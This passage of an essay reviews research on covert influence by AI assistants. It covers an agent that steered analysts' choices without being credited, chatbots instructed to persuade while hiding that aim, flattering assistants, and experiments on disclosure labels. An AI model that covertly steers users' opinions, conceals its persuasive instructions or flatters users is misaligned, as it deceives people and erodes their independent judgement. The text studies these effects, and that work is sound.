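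The agent also seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. In 77% of the decisions, it gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts probably had no opinion yet on how to weight a large farm, so the agent supplied one.

The study used one task with synthetic data, and the agent had instructions to advocate. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and almost a third had two years' experience or less. Someone who had studied farms for a decade might have resisted the agent more. Herdagdelen and colleagues also registered their plan of analysis only after the first 17 participants had started, so we can be less sure that early results did not influence it. This matters little for the 72-point effect, whose margin of error runs from 60 to 83, but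 more for results closer to the threshold of statistical significance.

### What they said afterwards

After finishing the work, the analysts explained each of their choices in writing, without access to the chat. Of the 50, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on all four technical decisions were about as confident as the others (71 out of 100, compared with 73).

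Most of them recalled most of their decisions accurately, but their accounts usually left out how those decisions came about. An analyst who knows that she measured yield per hectare can still defend that choice or reconsider it. A farmer who loses the advisory service can also challenge the choice on its merits without knowing who first suggested it.

Even that omission is partly due to how the question was worded. The questionnaire asked the analysts why they had chosen one option over the other, and a reason about farming is a proper answer to that. Many of them might have named the agent if someone had asked where the idea came from. The ownership rating is ambiguous too, since people may call a report their own because they will have to answer for it. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or the analysts simply went along with it.

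*The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports an experiment in which people came up with ideas and developed them into text, sometimes with an AI and sometimes alone, and later had to say which was which. Their odds of correctly attributing the text were 65% lower when they had used the AI only for the idea than when they had worked alone. For someone who would be right 90% of the time working alone (odds of 9 to 1), that drop would mean being right about 76% of the time. The drop was smaller when people had used the AI for both steps, so the mixed cases were the hardest to remember. People also overestimated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for text.

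Most real work with an AI is mixed in this way. The analysts chose the measure, the agent supplied the argument for it, and the analysts wrote the explanation.

### Why people misreport their own reasons

Long before chatbots, psychologists were studying whether people know what influences their judgements. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected them.

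Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe what caused their choice, so they name a plausible cause instead. Shoppers expect a product's quality to affect their choice, but not its position. An analyst likewise expects a decision about farmland to be explained by a reason about farmland, not by a coin toss.

Some of their evidence now looks weaker. The review relied partly on an experiment by Storms and Nisbett (1970), in which insomniacs fell asleep sooner after taking a dummy pill they thought would keep them alert. Kellogg and Baron repeated it in 1975 and found the opposite. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, also questioned the stocking study. If shoppers moved along the row and preferred each new pair that seemed no worse than the last, then their comparisons caused the choice, and they were not clearly wrong to deny that position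 affected it. It is safer to conclude that people often leave a real cause out of a sincere explanation than that they have no insight at all.

In research on choice blindness, people explain a choice they never made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person why they had picked it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified their choice with details that appeared only in the photograph they had turned down.

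Thomas Strandberg and colleagues tried the same trick on political opinions in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). They secretly changed some of the participants' survey answers to the opposite position. The 140 people in the first experiment corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, their opinions had moved toward the altered answers, and had moved considerably further among those who had given arguments for them. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results.

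That finding may help explain why people who wrote with a slanted autocomplete changed their minds more than people who only read its arguments. The writers were making an argument in their own document, much as the analysts put the agent's reasoning into a report with their names on it.

Other teams have reproduced choice blindness, but not all of its effects. A Swedish experiment found that altered answers could shift how people intended to vote, but *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik et al., 2017) found no such shift in Argentina. Its participants were also less confident about the altered answers they had failed to spot, so some trace of the original opinion seems to survive. Careful questioning may recover more of it. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin et al., 2013) repeated the photograph experiment but added an interview to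 help people relive how they had made their choice. Participants caught 80% of the swaps after the interview, compared with 33% without it.

People who change their minds tend to misremember what they thought before, which makes it even harder for them to tell which of their judgements came from an AI. Goethals and Reckman (1973), in *The perception of consistency in attitudes*, recorded high-school students' opinions on busing pupils to integrate schools, then put them in discussions where a well-prepared student argued the other side. Many changed their minds. When asked to recall their original answers, these students gave ones close to their new opinions. Wolfe and Williams found much the same in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (2018) with students who had read a one-sided text about smacking children.

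Experience doesn't seem to help much. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, describes a study that altered the asking prices on property listings. Estate agents' valuations followed the altered prices as closely as students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement. In the Anthropic trial, neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the AI agent's effect, the technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). Requarth says experts are good at spotting a bad suggestion, but he distinguishes this from noticing that their sense of the whole problem has shifted. He also says that nobody has yet tracked scientists using AI in their own field over time. The Anthropic trial, published five months later, does not fill that gap because its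 analysts were new to farming.

### Advice on moral dilemmas

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, researchers began asking users whether a chatbot had swayed them. *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) found that an early version gave contradictory advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. Participants then read a piece of that advice before judging such a dilemma themselves. Their judgements moved toward the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. The study involved 767 participants in total, according to bidt's *chatgpt and the influence on moral judgement*.

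After reading ChatGPT's advice, 80% of participants reported that it had not influenced them, according to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*. Yet their answers still tended to agree with whichever advice they had read, so at least some of them must have been mistaken, although nobody could say which. The 80% figure alone does not show this, because if the advice had changed one person's answer in five, the other four would have been right to say that it had not changed theirs.

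Later experiments used newer models and real conversations. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, had 130 people judge two dilemmas of the same kind and then read an AI's arguments against their answers. More than 30% reversed their judgement on each dilemma. Neither trust in AI nor experience with language models predicted who would. Some people change their answer just because they are asked again, so the AI may not have caused every reversal.

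*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) uses a design that deals with this problem. Each of 53 people discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement and four with a chatbot that had no such instructions. Their judgements shifted only on the scenarios they discussed with the persuasive chatbot, becoming stricter or more lenient as its instructions required. People found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and did not realise that one was trying to persuade them. The shift was larger two weeks later, which is unusual because persuasion tends to fade. With a sample this small, the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

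Krügel and colleagues also asked why people follow such advice. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), they found that people followed a bare recommendation as readily as one with an argument. The same was true when people believed the advice came from a human. People may follow advice simply because it spares them a hard choice.

### Is it just learning?

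An obvious reply is that the analysts had merely learned something. Few people remember who taught them that correlation does not prove causation, and they are no worse off for it. If the agent gave an analyst a good reason to measure yield per hectare, the reason is now hers, and it is just as good whoever supplied it. Following the agent may also have been sensible. Only 3 of the 50 analysts who used it made serious errors, compared with 6 of another 11 who worked without AI. (Those 11 had chosen to do so, which makes the comparison rough.)

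This reply works for arguments that a person can check in full. Someone who follows a proof doesn't need to know who wrote it. But the case for one measure of productivity depends on the case for the other, and the analysts mostly heard one side. If the coin had landed the other way, they would have heard a comparably good argument for yield per dollar. The quality of the argument explains why they found their choice reasonable, but not why they chose one measure over the other. To judge whether they had heard enough, they needed to know how the agent picked its side.

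Moral advice that works equally well without an argument fits the idea of learning even less well. Feeling that you have learned something doesn't show that you have, either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI argued either for or against the theory, and it could raise or lower belief substantially, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative than people who heard the case against it did.

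Costello and colleagues also found that later corrections reversed the false beliefs, and that instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it far worse at spreading them. But such an instruction would not have helped the analysts, because the agent had already been told to be honest, and it would not have helped Ana, because her assistant told her nothing false.

### When thousands of people hear the same preference

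The influence was easier to find in the trial than it would be in ordinary use, because two analysts who compared notes might have discovered that their agents disagreed. Outside the trial, no coin assigns the agent a preference. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, Cornelißen reports. Analysts in different organisations would therefore tend to get the same advice, and if they compared notes, they would probably take their agreement as confirmation.

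Ten cooperatives with similar data might each hire an analyst, who has to choose between two defensible measures of productivity. If the analysts chose independently and were equally likely to pick either measure, at least eight would agree about 11% of the time. If they all used an agent with the same preference and each followed it 86% of the time, at least eight would choose the agent's preferred measure about 85% of the time. A ministry reading the ten reports would think the profession had a settled view. According to IT之家, Herdagdelen and colleagues warn of this kind of false consensus and add that it could make reviews of AI safety less independent.

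Textbooks also teach thousands of people to prefer the same method, and this is widely accepted. Analysts can usually say which method they learned and where, and critics can read the textbook and argue with it. In the trial, however, analysts did not mention the agent in 85% of their accounts, so a reader would not know there was a common source to examine.

Knowing the source of a judgement also matters when that source turns out to be faulty. Suppose the developer discovers a year later that a quirk in training made its agent favour yield per hectare. The ten cooperatives would need to reopen only the reports in which the agent had settled the question. The analysts' memories would be a poor guide to which reports those were, since most would remember only a good argument about land. The conversations might identify them, if anyone had saved copies.

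## Do small unnoticed influences add up to a shift in values?

Most experiments so far have lasted a single session, but many people use an assistant every day. A slant that hardly changes anyone's opinions in one conversation might still change them over hundreds. The best test of this appeared in November 2026, and its result is reassuring.

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

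Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert argument shifted answers by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and the margin of error would be roughly 0.09 standard deviations either way, or perhaps 0.05 if the analysis adjusted for people's initial views. The estimated effect of the covert chatbot is so small that the true effect could easily be zero. It could also be two or three times the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be near 0.36.

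The average also mixes people who heard a lot of the argument with people who may have heard none, because the chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up. If only one participant in ten ever mentioned it, an average shift of 0.034 would mean a shift of 0.34 among those who did, about as much as the open conversation achieved. If everyone mentioned it weekly, the covert arguments must have been weak. Attitude scores alone cannot show which case is true, or how many participants noticed what the chatbot was doing. The average is the right figure for an election, since an assistant cannot argue with voters about a policy they never raise, but it is less informative about someone like Ana, who asked about the subject.

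### Why laboratory effects are larger

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two such experiments with 19,145 participants.

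*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the hardest laboratory test so far, compared AI systems with laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems moved ratings about 14 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the elite debaters moved them 8.3 points more. Eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them helped the debaters narrow the gap but not close it.

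Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted how much people were persuaded better than the number of accurate claims did.

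This probably explains much of the gap between the laboratory results and Kalla's. An assistant can hardly work 37 claims about economic policy into a conversation about a spreadsheet without the user noticing. A slant is easier to hide when people are shopping, because they want suggestions about what to choose, and Salvi and colleagues found large covert effects in that setting.

Laboratory conditions favour the persuader in other ways too. The debaters voted for the policies they expected to argue most persuasively, and every other group used the same list. Participants had agreed to spend a quarter of an hour on the subject. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) suggests that people who agree to this may not hold their views very firmly. He reports that when one campaign used chatbots to text voters before the 2026 American midterms, only 1.7% replied. At that rate, a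 campaign that texted a million voters would get replies from 17,000. If the texts worked as well on them as Kalla's open conversation, the campaign would change about 3,600 answers, or fewer than four for every thousand voters texted.

Tadepalli also points out that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because polls miss for many reasons and a larger swing toward the Democrats could have hidden a small one toward the Republicans.

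Text messages and advertisements also have to win people's attention, whereas people open an assistant because they want its answer. They may be less guarded with it, too. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued with people about matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. Few people care deeply about when to exercise, so the effect may not carry over to abortion or immigration.

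A small change in attitude doesn't rule out a larger change in behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), one experiment raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points, but the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Gorodnichenko and Heil's *What Would Jeeves Do?* (2026) studied about 4,000 Americans, some of whom had up to five minutes to discuss inflation with an AI assistant. People mostly asked about their budgets, and the assistant generally told them to cut back. The advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending but left their understanding of economics largely unchanged, so a survey of economic opinions would have missed most of the effect.

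### From one user to ten million

One percentage point of 10 million users is 100,000 people, and the effect on a country depends on which way they move. If half the users have an assistant that leans toward a policy and half have one that leans against it, about 50,000 people move each way and the totals don't change. If every assistant leans the same way, all 100,000 move that way, and the margin between the two sides changes by 200,000.

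The real number would probably be lower. Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought, so it could in principle have changed anyone's answer. A slant that all assistants share would often reach people who already agree with it. If half of the people it reaches already agree, about 50,000 people would switch.

Slants in opposite directions cancel out only in the total. The 50,000 people who moved in each direction still changed their minds under an influence they may not have noticed, and each of them might object if they knew. Pettit's argument about domination applies to them as much as to people who lose a vote.

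Models from different firms are also quite likely to share slants, because firms train them on much the same text and in similar ways. The assistant's advice to spend less is a possible example. It may be sound for each household, but one household's spending is another's income, so if millions of people cut back at once, they could slow the economy without anyone having planned it.

Small pushes might also build up over time, depending on how fast they fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British participants retained between 36% and 42% of the change in their views a month after talking to an AI. Suppose that an assistant's slant adds half a point each month, roughly the rate in Kalla's experiment, and that two-fifths of the total survives from each month to the next. The shift would be 0.5 points after the first month, 0.7 after the second and 0.78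 after the third. It would level off at about 0.83 points (0.5 divided by 1 − 0.4), however long the person used the assistant.

But opinions don't seem to fade at a steady rate. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. A steady rate would have left less than 0.2 points. About a seventh of the effect had survived. If that seventh is permanent, an influence of half a point a month would leave a lasting shift of nearly one point a year, and between eight and nine points in a decade.

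That would be a large change in public opinion, and an eight-week experiment could not detect it. But the calculation assumes that the remainder never fades and that the hundredth push works as well as the first, and nobody knows whether either is true.

### From opinions to values

Ana could vote for the apartment buildings and still care about the same things as before. Values are broader than policy opinions. They are principles, such as loyalty or independence, that a person brings to many decisions.

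An assistant might affect a value through questions that seem unrelated. It might favor personal choice over family duty when someone asks about a job abroad, and again when they ask who should look after a widowed father. Kalla's experiment covered one policy, so it could not have detected this. Suppose a questionnaire has 50 questions about family duty, and the assistant shifts each answer by 0.034 standard deviations in the same direction. If people's answers to any two questions correlate at 0.2, their overall scores shift by about 0.07 standard deviations. That is about twice the shift on a single question, because people's quirks on single questions partly cancel out when the answers are added together, while the assistant's influence does not. The overall shift is still small, and adding more questions would barely increase it.

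*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of AI and values, used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic. The researchers count a value judgement as distorted when it is not true to the person's own values. A transcript rarely reveals those values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for distortion, meaning how far the user handed moral judgement over to the AI.

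They rated that potential as mild, moderate or severe. In a mild case, the user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on a question of values but still decides for themselves. In a moderate case, the user treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong and might ask it whether they are a good person. In a severe case, the user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI and may say that they trust nobody else's.

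Severe cases occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have at least 10,000 severe cases daily. These rates are approximate, because the classifier was checked only for coming within one step of human raters, which it did more than 95% of the time. That is a loose standard on a four-step scale. In the moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked for the AI's judgment themselves, often about a partner or relative, and seldom disputed it.

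Sharma and colleagues also looked for users whose value judgements had actually gone against their own values, and found none in the 1.5 million conversations. They do not treat this as good news, since their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. It could not have found an influence the user never noticed.

The researchers also looked at how users rated these exchanges, using another sample of more than 500,000 conversations that people had marked with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting value judgements got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average where there were signs that someone's judgement had actually gone against their values, but this finding is close to circular because the researchers identified such cases partly by the user's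 regret.

People may simply like getting a clear answer, and they may have been right to take it. But if a firm used ratings to look for users who were handing over their moral judgement, those users would look like satisfied customers. Training its models on those ratings could also make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much.

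All of these findings concern people who openly ask an AI what is right. Someone who asks for news summaries and gets a slight slant each time would probably count as a mild case or not at all. The study therefore provides little evidence about diffuse influence, which consists of many small pushes spread over people, topics and time.

The closest thing to a trial of values over time is the experiment from the previous section, in which a chatbot's effect on moral judgements grew over two weeks. By contrast, when people adjust their values to match other people's, the change usually fades within about three days, according to *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. However, the chatbot changed how wrong people thought an act was more consistently than it changed how severely they wanted to punish it, and someone whose values had changed would presumably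 revise both. The chatbot also had instructions to persuade, which ordinary assistants mostly lack.

Beyond this, there is no evidence on values. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned people to use or avoid an assistant for a year and measured their values before and after. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, counts shaping preferences as persuasion and considers AI persuasion as a whole much harder to measure than skill at mathematics or cybersecurity. Existing measurements don't show whether assistants are changing people's values.

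### Are people becoming more alike?

If assistants shared a slant and it was changing what people think, people should be growing more alike. Their writing gives some evidence of this. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas more creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another than the stories written without them.

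Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) found a similar effect across cultures, in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as a favourite food or festival. When an AI suggested words, the Indian participants' writing became more like the Americans'.

These are changes in expression. A woman who accepts a suggested sentence about Christmas will still celebrate Diwali. But the autocomplete experiments found that writing with a slanted assistant can change the writer's opinions, so expression and opinion are not completely separate.

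Assistants can also make people's views diverge. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with AI most often distorted users' beliefs when the AI agreed too enthusiastically with what they already thought. An assistant that flatters both a socialist and a libertarian makes each more certain and moves their views further apart. If assistants also push all users in the same direction, users could drift apart on questions they feel strongly about while growing more alike on those they have never considered. Measuring average opinion would not reveal the divergence, and measuring how much people disagree might reveal neither change if the two offset each other.

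### No author and no comparison group

Diffuse influence is hard to find for three reasons. First, it may be unintentional. Kalla knew which way his chatbot leaned because he had built it to lean that way. But a slant that comes from training may not reflect any instruction, so there may be no internal document to leak.

A second difficulty is finding people to compare users with. Kalla compared the covert chatbot with an unmodified one. If the unmodified chatbot had its own slant, both groups were exposed to it, so its effect cancelled out when the groups were compared. The experiment could therefore measure the effect of an added slant, but not that of the model's ordinary slant, which reaches everybody.

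To measure the ordinary slant, researchers would need to compare AI users with people who don't use AI. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users when Sharma and colleagues were writing. People who avoid AI differ from users in age, work and probably temperament, so a difference in values would be weak evidence of AI's influence. They are also exposed to AI indirectly, through articles, emails and speeches that other people wrote with an assistant. Randomly assigning people to use or avoid AI would make the groups comparable, but it wouldn't remove this indirect exposure.

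Change is also slow, and many other things happen in the meantime. Suppose support for new housing in Ana's town rose from 44% to 50% over ten years, and assistants were responsible for two of those six points. In the same decade, rents went up, some older homeowners moved away and the local paper was sold. Nobody could identify the two points by looking at the trend, and a sceptic could explain all six without mentioning AI. Even a randomised study would need a very large sample to detect an effect this size.

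### When the grievance never forms

The political theorist Steven Lukes described a kind of power that works this way. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he argued that researchers miss much of how people use power when they look only at who wins open disagreements. Powerful groups can also keep an issue off the agenda, so that the people who care about it never get a decision. Lukes thought the most effective power shapes what people want, so that they have no grievance to raise.

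One of his main examples was Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, passed a law against pollution in 1949, but Gary, where one company, U.S. Steel, dominated, did not pass one until 1962. U.S. Steel did very little to oppose a law. For years its reputation was enough to stop anyone from pressing for one.

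This is the worst case for contestation. The citizens Pettit describes have a complaint and need somewhere to take it. Felstiner and colleagues describe people who never perceive their injury, and Lukes adds that another party's power may be why they don't. If an assistant gradually led Ana to care less about having a say in what is built on her street, she would not feel she had lost anything, so even a perfect complaints procedure would not help her.

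Critics of Lukes ask how anyone can tell that a contented person has a hidden grievance. Perhaps people in Gary preferred steelworkers' wages to clean air. Lukes answered that people's real interests are what they would choose independently of the power in question. By this standard, Ana would have to decide what she wanted without the assistant's influence, then see whether it differed from what she wants now.

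Crenson had some support for that kind of claim because he could compare East Chicago with Gary. AI allows no such comparison, since nearly every town now has the same few assistants. This makes Lukes's theory hard to apply without assuming that people who disagree with the theorist want the wrong things. The theory also cannot show that anyone has changed people's values.

Lukes's theory treats accidental influence more strictly than Pettit's. Lukes thought that someone could exercise power without knowing the effects, provided they could have found out. His example was a drug company that sells a dangerous medicine because it failed to check. By that standard, a firm that could test its assistant for slant but never does is responsible for the slant, though not for effects that nobody could yet have measured.

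### Parents, schools and newspapers

Families, schools and the media also shape people's values without their noticing, and on a far larger scale than anyone has shown for AI. Most people would not feel wronged to find out that a grandmother had taught them to value punctuality. Sharma and colleagues similarly concede that children properly defer to their parents and that treating doctors as authorities is common and appropriate.

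The objection is right that unnoticed changes in someone's values aren't always wrong. Raising a child involves such changes, so the complaint against AI firms has to be about something other than the change going unnoticed.

One candidate is the number of independent influences. Suppose that every source leans one point in a random direction, and that each reaches an equal share of the population. With *n* independent sources, the average lean across everybody is typically about 1/√*n* points. For 10 million sets of parents that is 0.0003 points. For 1,000 local newspapers it is 0.03. For three AI firms it is nearly 0.6, and if the three have trained their models on similar text, it will be closer to the full point. Parents certainly affect their own children more than an assistant does, but they pull in so many directions that they hardly move a country. (They are not fully independent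 either, since neighbours share churches and newspapers.)

Concentration also gives a few people control. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if everyone comes to rely on persuasive AI, power may pass to the firms that supply it, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Such a firm could change what 10 million children hear within a week, which no group of parents could do.

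Still, many people relied on the same few sources before AI assistants existed. Three networks dominated American television in the 1960s, and many governments set a single curriculum for every school. An assistant may even expose some people to more views. A teenager in a strict household, or a reader in a town with one newspaper, can ask it for arguments that nobody around them will make. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Assistants often give such reasons, and can do so better than television could.

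So concentration alone does not set AI apart from television and school curricula, but those were public. Everyone who watched the evening news saw the same broadcast, and a critic could record it and count the minutes each candidate received. Where influence over values is most concentrated, societies have also built ways to object, such as elected school boards and broadcasting rules. Ana could read her assistant's answer aloud at a public meeting, but the firm could reply that it was one answer out of millions, and nobody in the room would know what the other voters had been told.

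## Does telling people about an influence help them resist or challenge it?

An obvious remedy for unnoticed influence is to make firms tell people about it, but there are several things a firm could tell them. The assistant on Ana's local news site might come with any of these notices:

- "You are talking to an AI."
- "A developers' association pays for this assistant."
- "This assistant has instructions to present the housing measure favourably."
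- "This assistant uses your address and your earlier questions to choose its arguments."
- "The assistant you used last month favoured the housing measure" (in an email after the vote).

Identity disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with an AI. Intent disclosure means telling them what the AI has been instructed to achieve, and how. A notice might help Ana resist the assistant, so that its answer changes her mind less. It might also help her challenge the firm by giving her something to object to. Most experiments have focused on resistance.

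### An AI label and a statement of intent

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, looked at both resisting and challenging an influence. They asked 1,500 British adults to rate one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then chatted with a campaign's AI chatbot, which had instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence and not to reveal that aim. Afterwards they rated the policy again.

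One group saw an ordinary chat window. Another first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a sentence saying that they were about to talk to a chatbot, not a person. A banner repeated this during the chat. For the last group, the card also included a warning that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion, the position it would argue for, and the opening part of its instructions, including the order to hide its aim. Their banner mentioned the aim too. The chatbot's server had no information about who was in which group, so the chatbot could not adapt to the notices.

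Attitudes moved 12.6 points toward the chatbot's position among people who got no notice, 13.1 points among those who saw the AI label, and 6.3 points among those who saw the chatbot's aim and instructions.

The first two figures look the same, but an experiment can miss a real difference if it is small. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference big enough to matter. They set that threshold at 3.7 points before the experiment, and the data ruled out the label lowering or raising persuasion by that much. After adjusting for people's initial views, they estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way. So the label probably removed no more than a sixth of the chatbot's effect.

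Of the people shown the label, 97.8% remembered it, so few had overlooked it. But in the group without a label, 98% also knew that they had been talking to an AI, and almost 30% falsely remembered seeing a label.

The statement of intent gave people information they did not already have. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain why it worked with the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. In this model, people who recognise an attempt to persuade them treat what they hear differently. For example, a diner who learns that the waiter earns a bonus for selling the fish will hear "the fish is excellent tonight" as a sales pitch. In the experiment, people who saw the statement of intent were more aware of the attempt to persuade them and reported arguing back more in their heads, but they were not noticeably angrier. In the chat, 15.5% of them openly disagreed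 with the chatbot, about twice the share in the other groups.

It is hard to say exactly how much persuasion the statement prevented. Nobody in the experiment had a neutral conversation, so some of the 12.6 points may come from answering the same questions twice. If so, the statement removed more than half of the real effect. On the other hand, people who have just read that a chatbot is meant to change their opinion may be reluctant to admit that it did.

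### From resisting to blaming

The statement of intent was also the only notice that turned people against the campaign. People who saw it found the campaign's methods less acceptable than people who saw only the AI label did, and they supported stronger penalties. In Felstiner and colleagues' terms for disputes, they had moved from naming towards blaming. The AI label had no such effect, presumably because using a chatbot is not in itself a reason to blame a campaign.

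The "penalties" that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured were only participants' ratings of statements, such as that an organisation using this approach is untrustworthy or that the public should hold it accountable. Intent disclosure raised the average rating from about 3.5 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, so the typical participant still slightly opposed a penalty. The result shows that intent disclosure makes people somewhat readier to object, but nobody had to file a complaint, which would take more effort.

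It is also unclear what people were objecting to, because the card revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and its order to keep the aim secret all at once. The secrecy may have bothered them most. A campaign that had to publish its instructions would presumably delete the order to keep the aim secret, and nobody knows how much of the penalty or the resistance would remain.

Another reason a real notice would probably do less than this one is that fewer people would take it in. Participants had to keep the card on screen for at least ten seconds, and 79.1% later remembered the statement of intent. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the notice reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among people who took it in. If only one real user in ten did so, the average reduction would be less than one point. They also warn that people may grow used to such notices and stop reacting.

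### When does it matter that the speaker is an AI?

If AI labels fail only because people already know they are talking to an AI, a label should work where people don't know. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested such a case in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. In the last group, 39% thought a human had written the message and only 31% thought an AI had.

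The messages raised support by nearly 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. The gap between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a margin of error of just under 2. So even a label that tells people something new may not weaken a written argument. But the label described the AI as an expert, which may have given it some authority. Among older participants, though, messages with the AI label were about 3 points less persuasive than messages with the human label. The experiment also reflects how Americans saw AI in 2024.

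Labels work better on pictures than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Learning that an AI made a picture of a flooded street removes the reason to believe there was a flood, because the picture is evidence only if someone took it at the scene, whereas an argument for apartment buildings doesn't depend on its source in this way.

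In conversations, knowing that the speaker is an AI, as Ana did from the start, seems to have small effects that point in different directions. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories even when they take it for a human. By contrast, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots do this despite coming across as AI, which implies that a human-seeming one might do better. In Tomaino's experiments, people who knew they were arguing with an AI changed their minds more.

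### A warning about chatbots in general

Schools and newspapers could warn people without AI firms' cooperation. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They told participants that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

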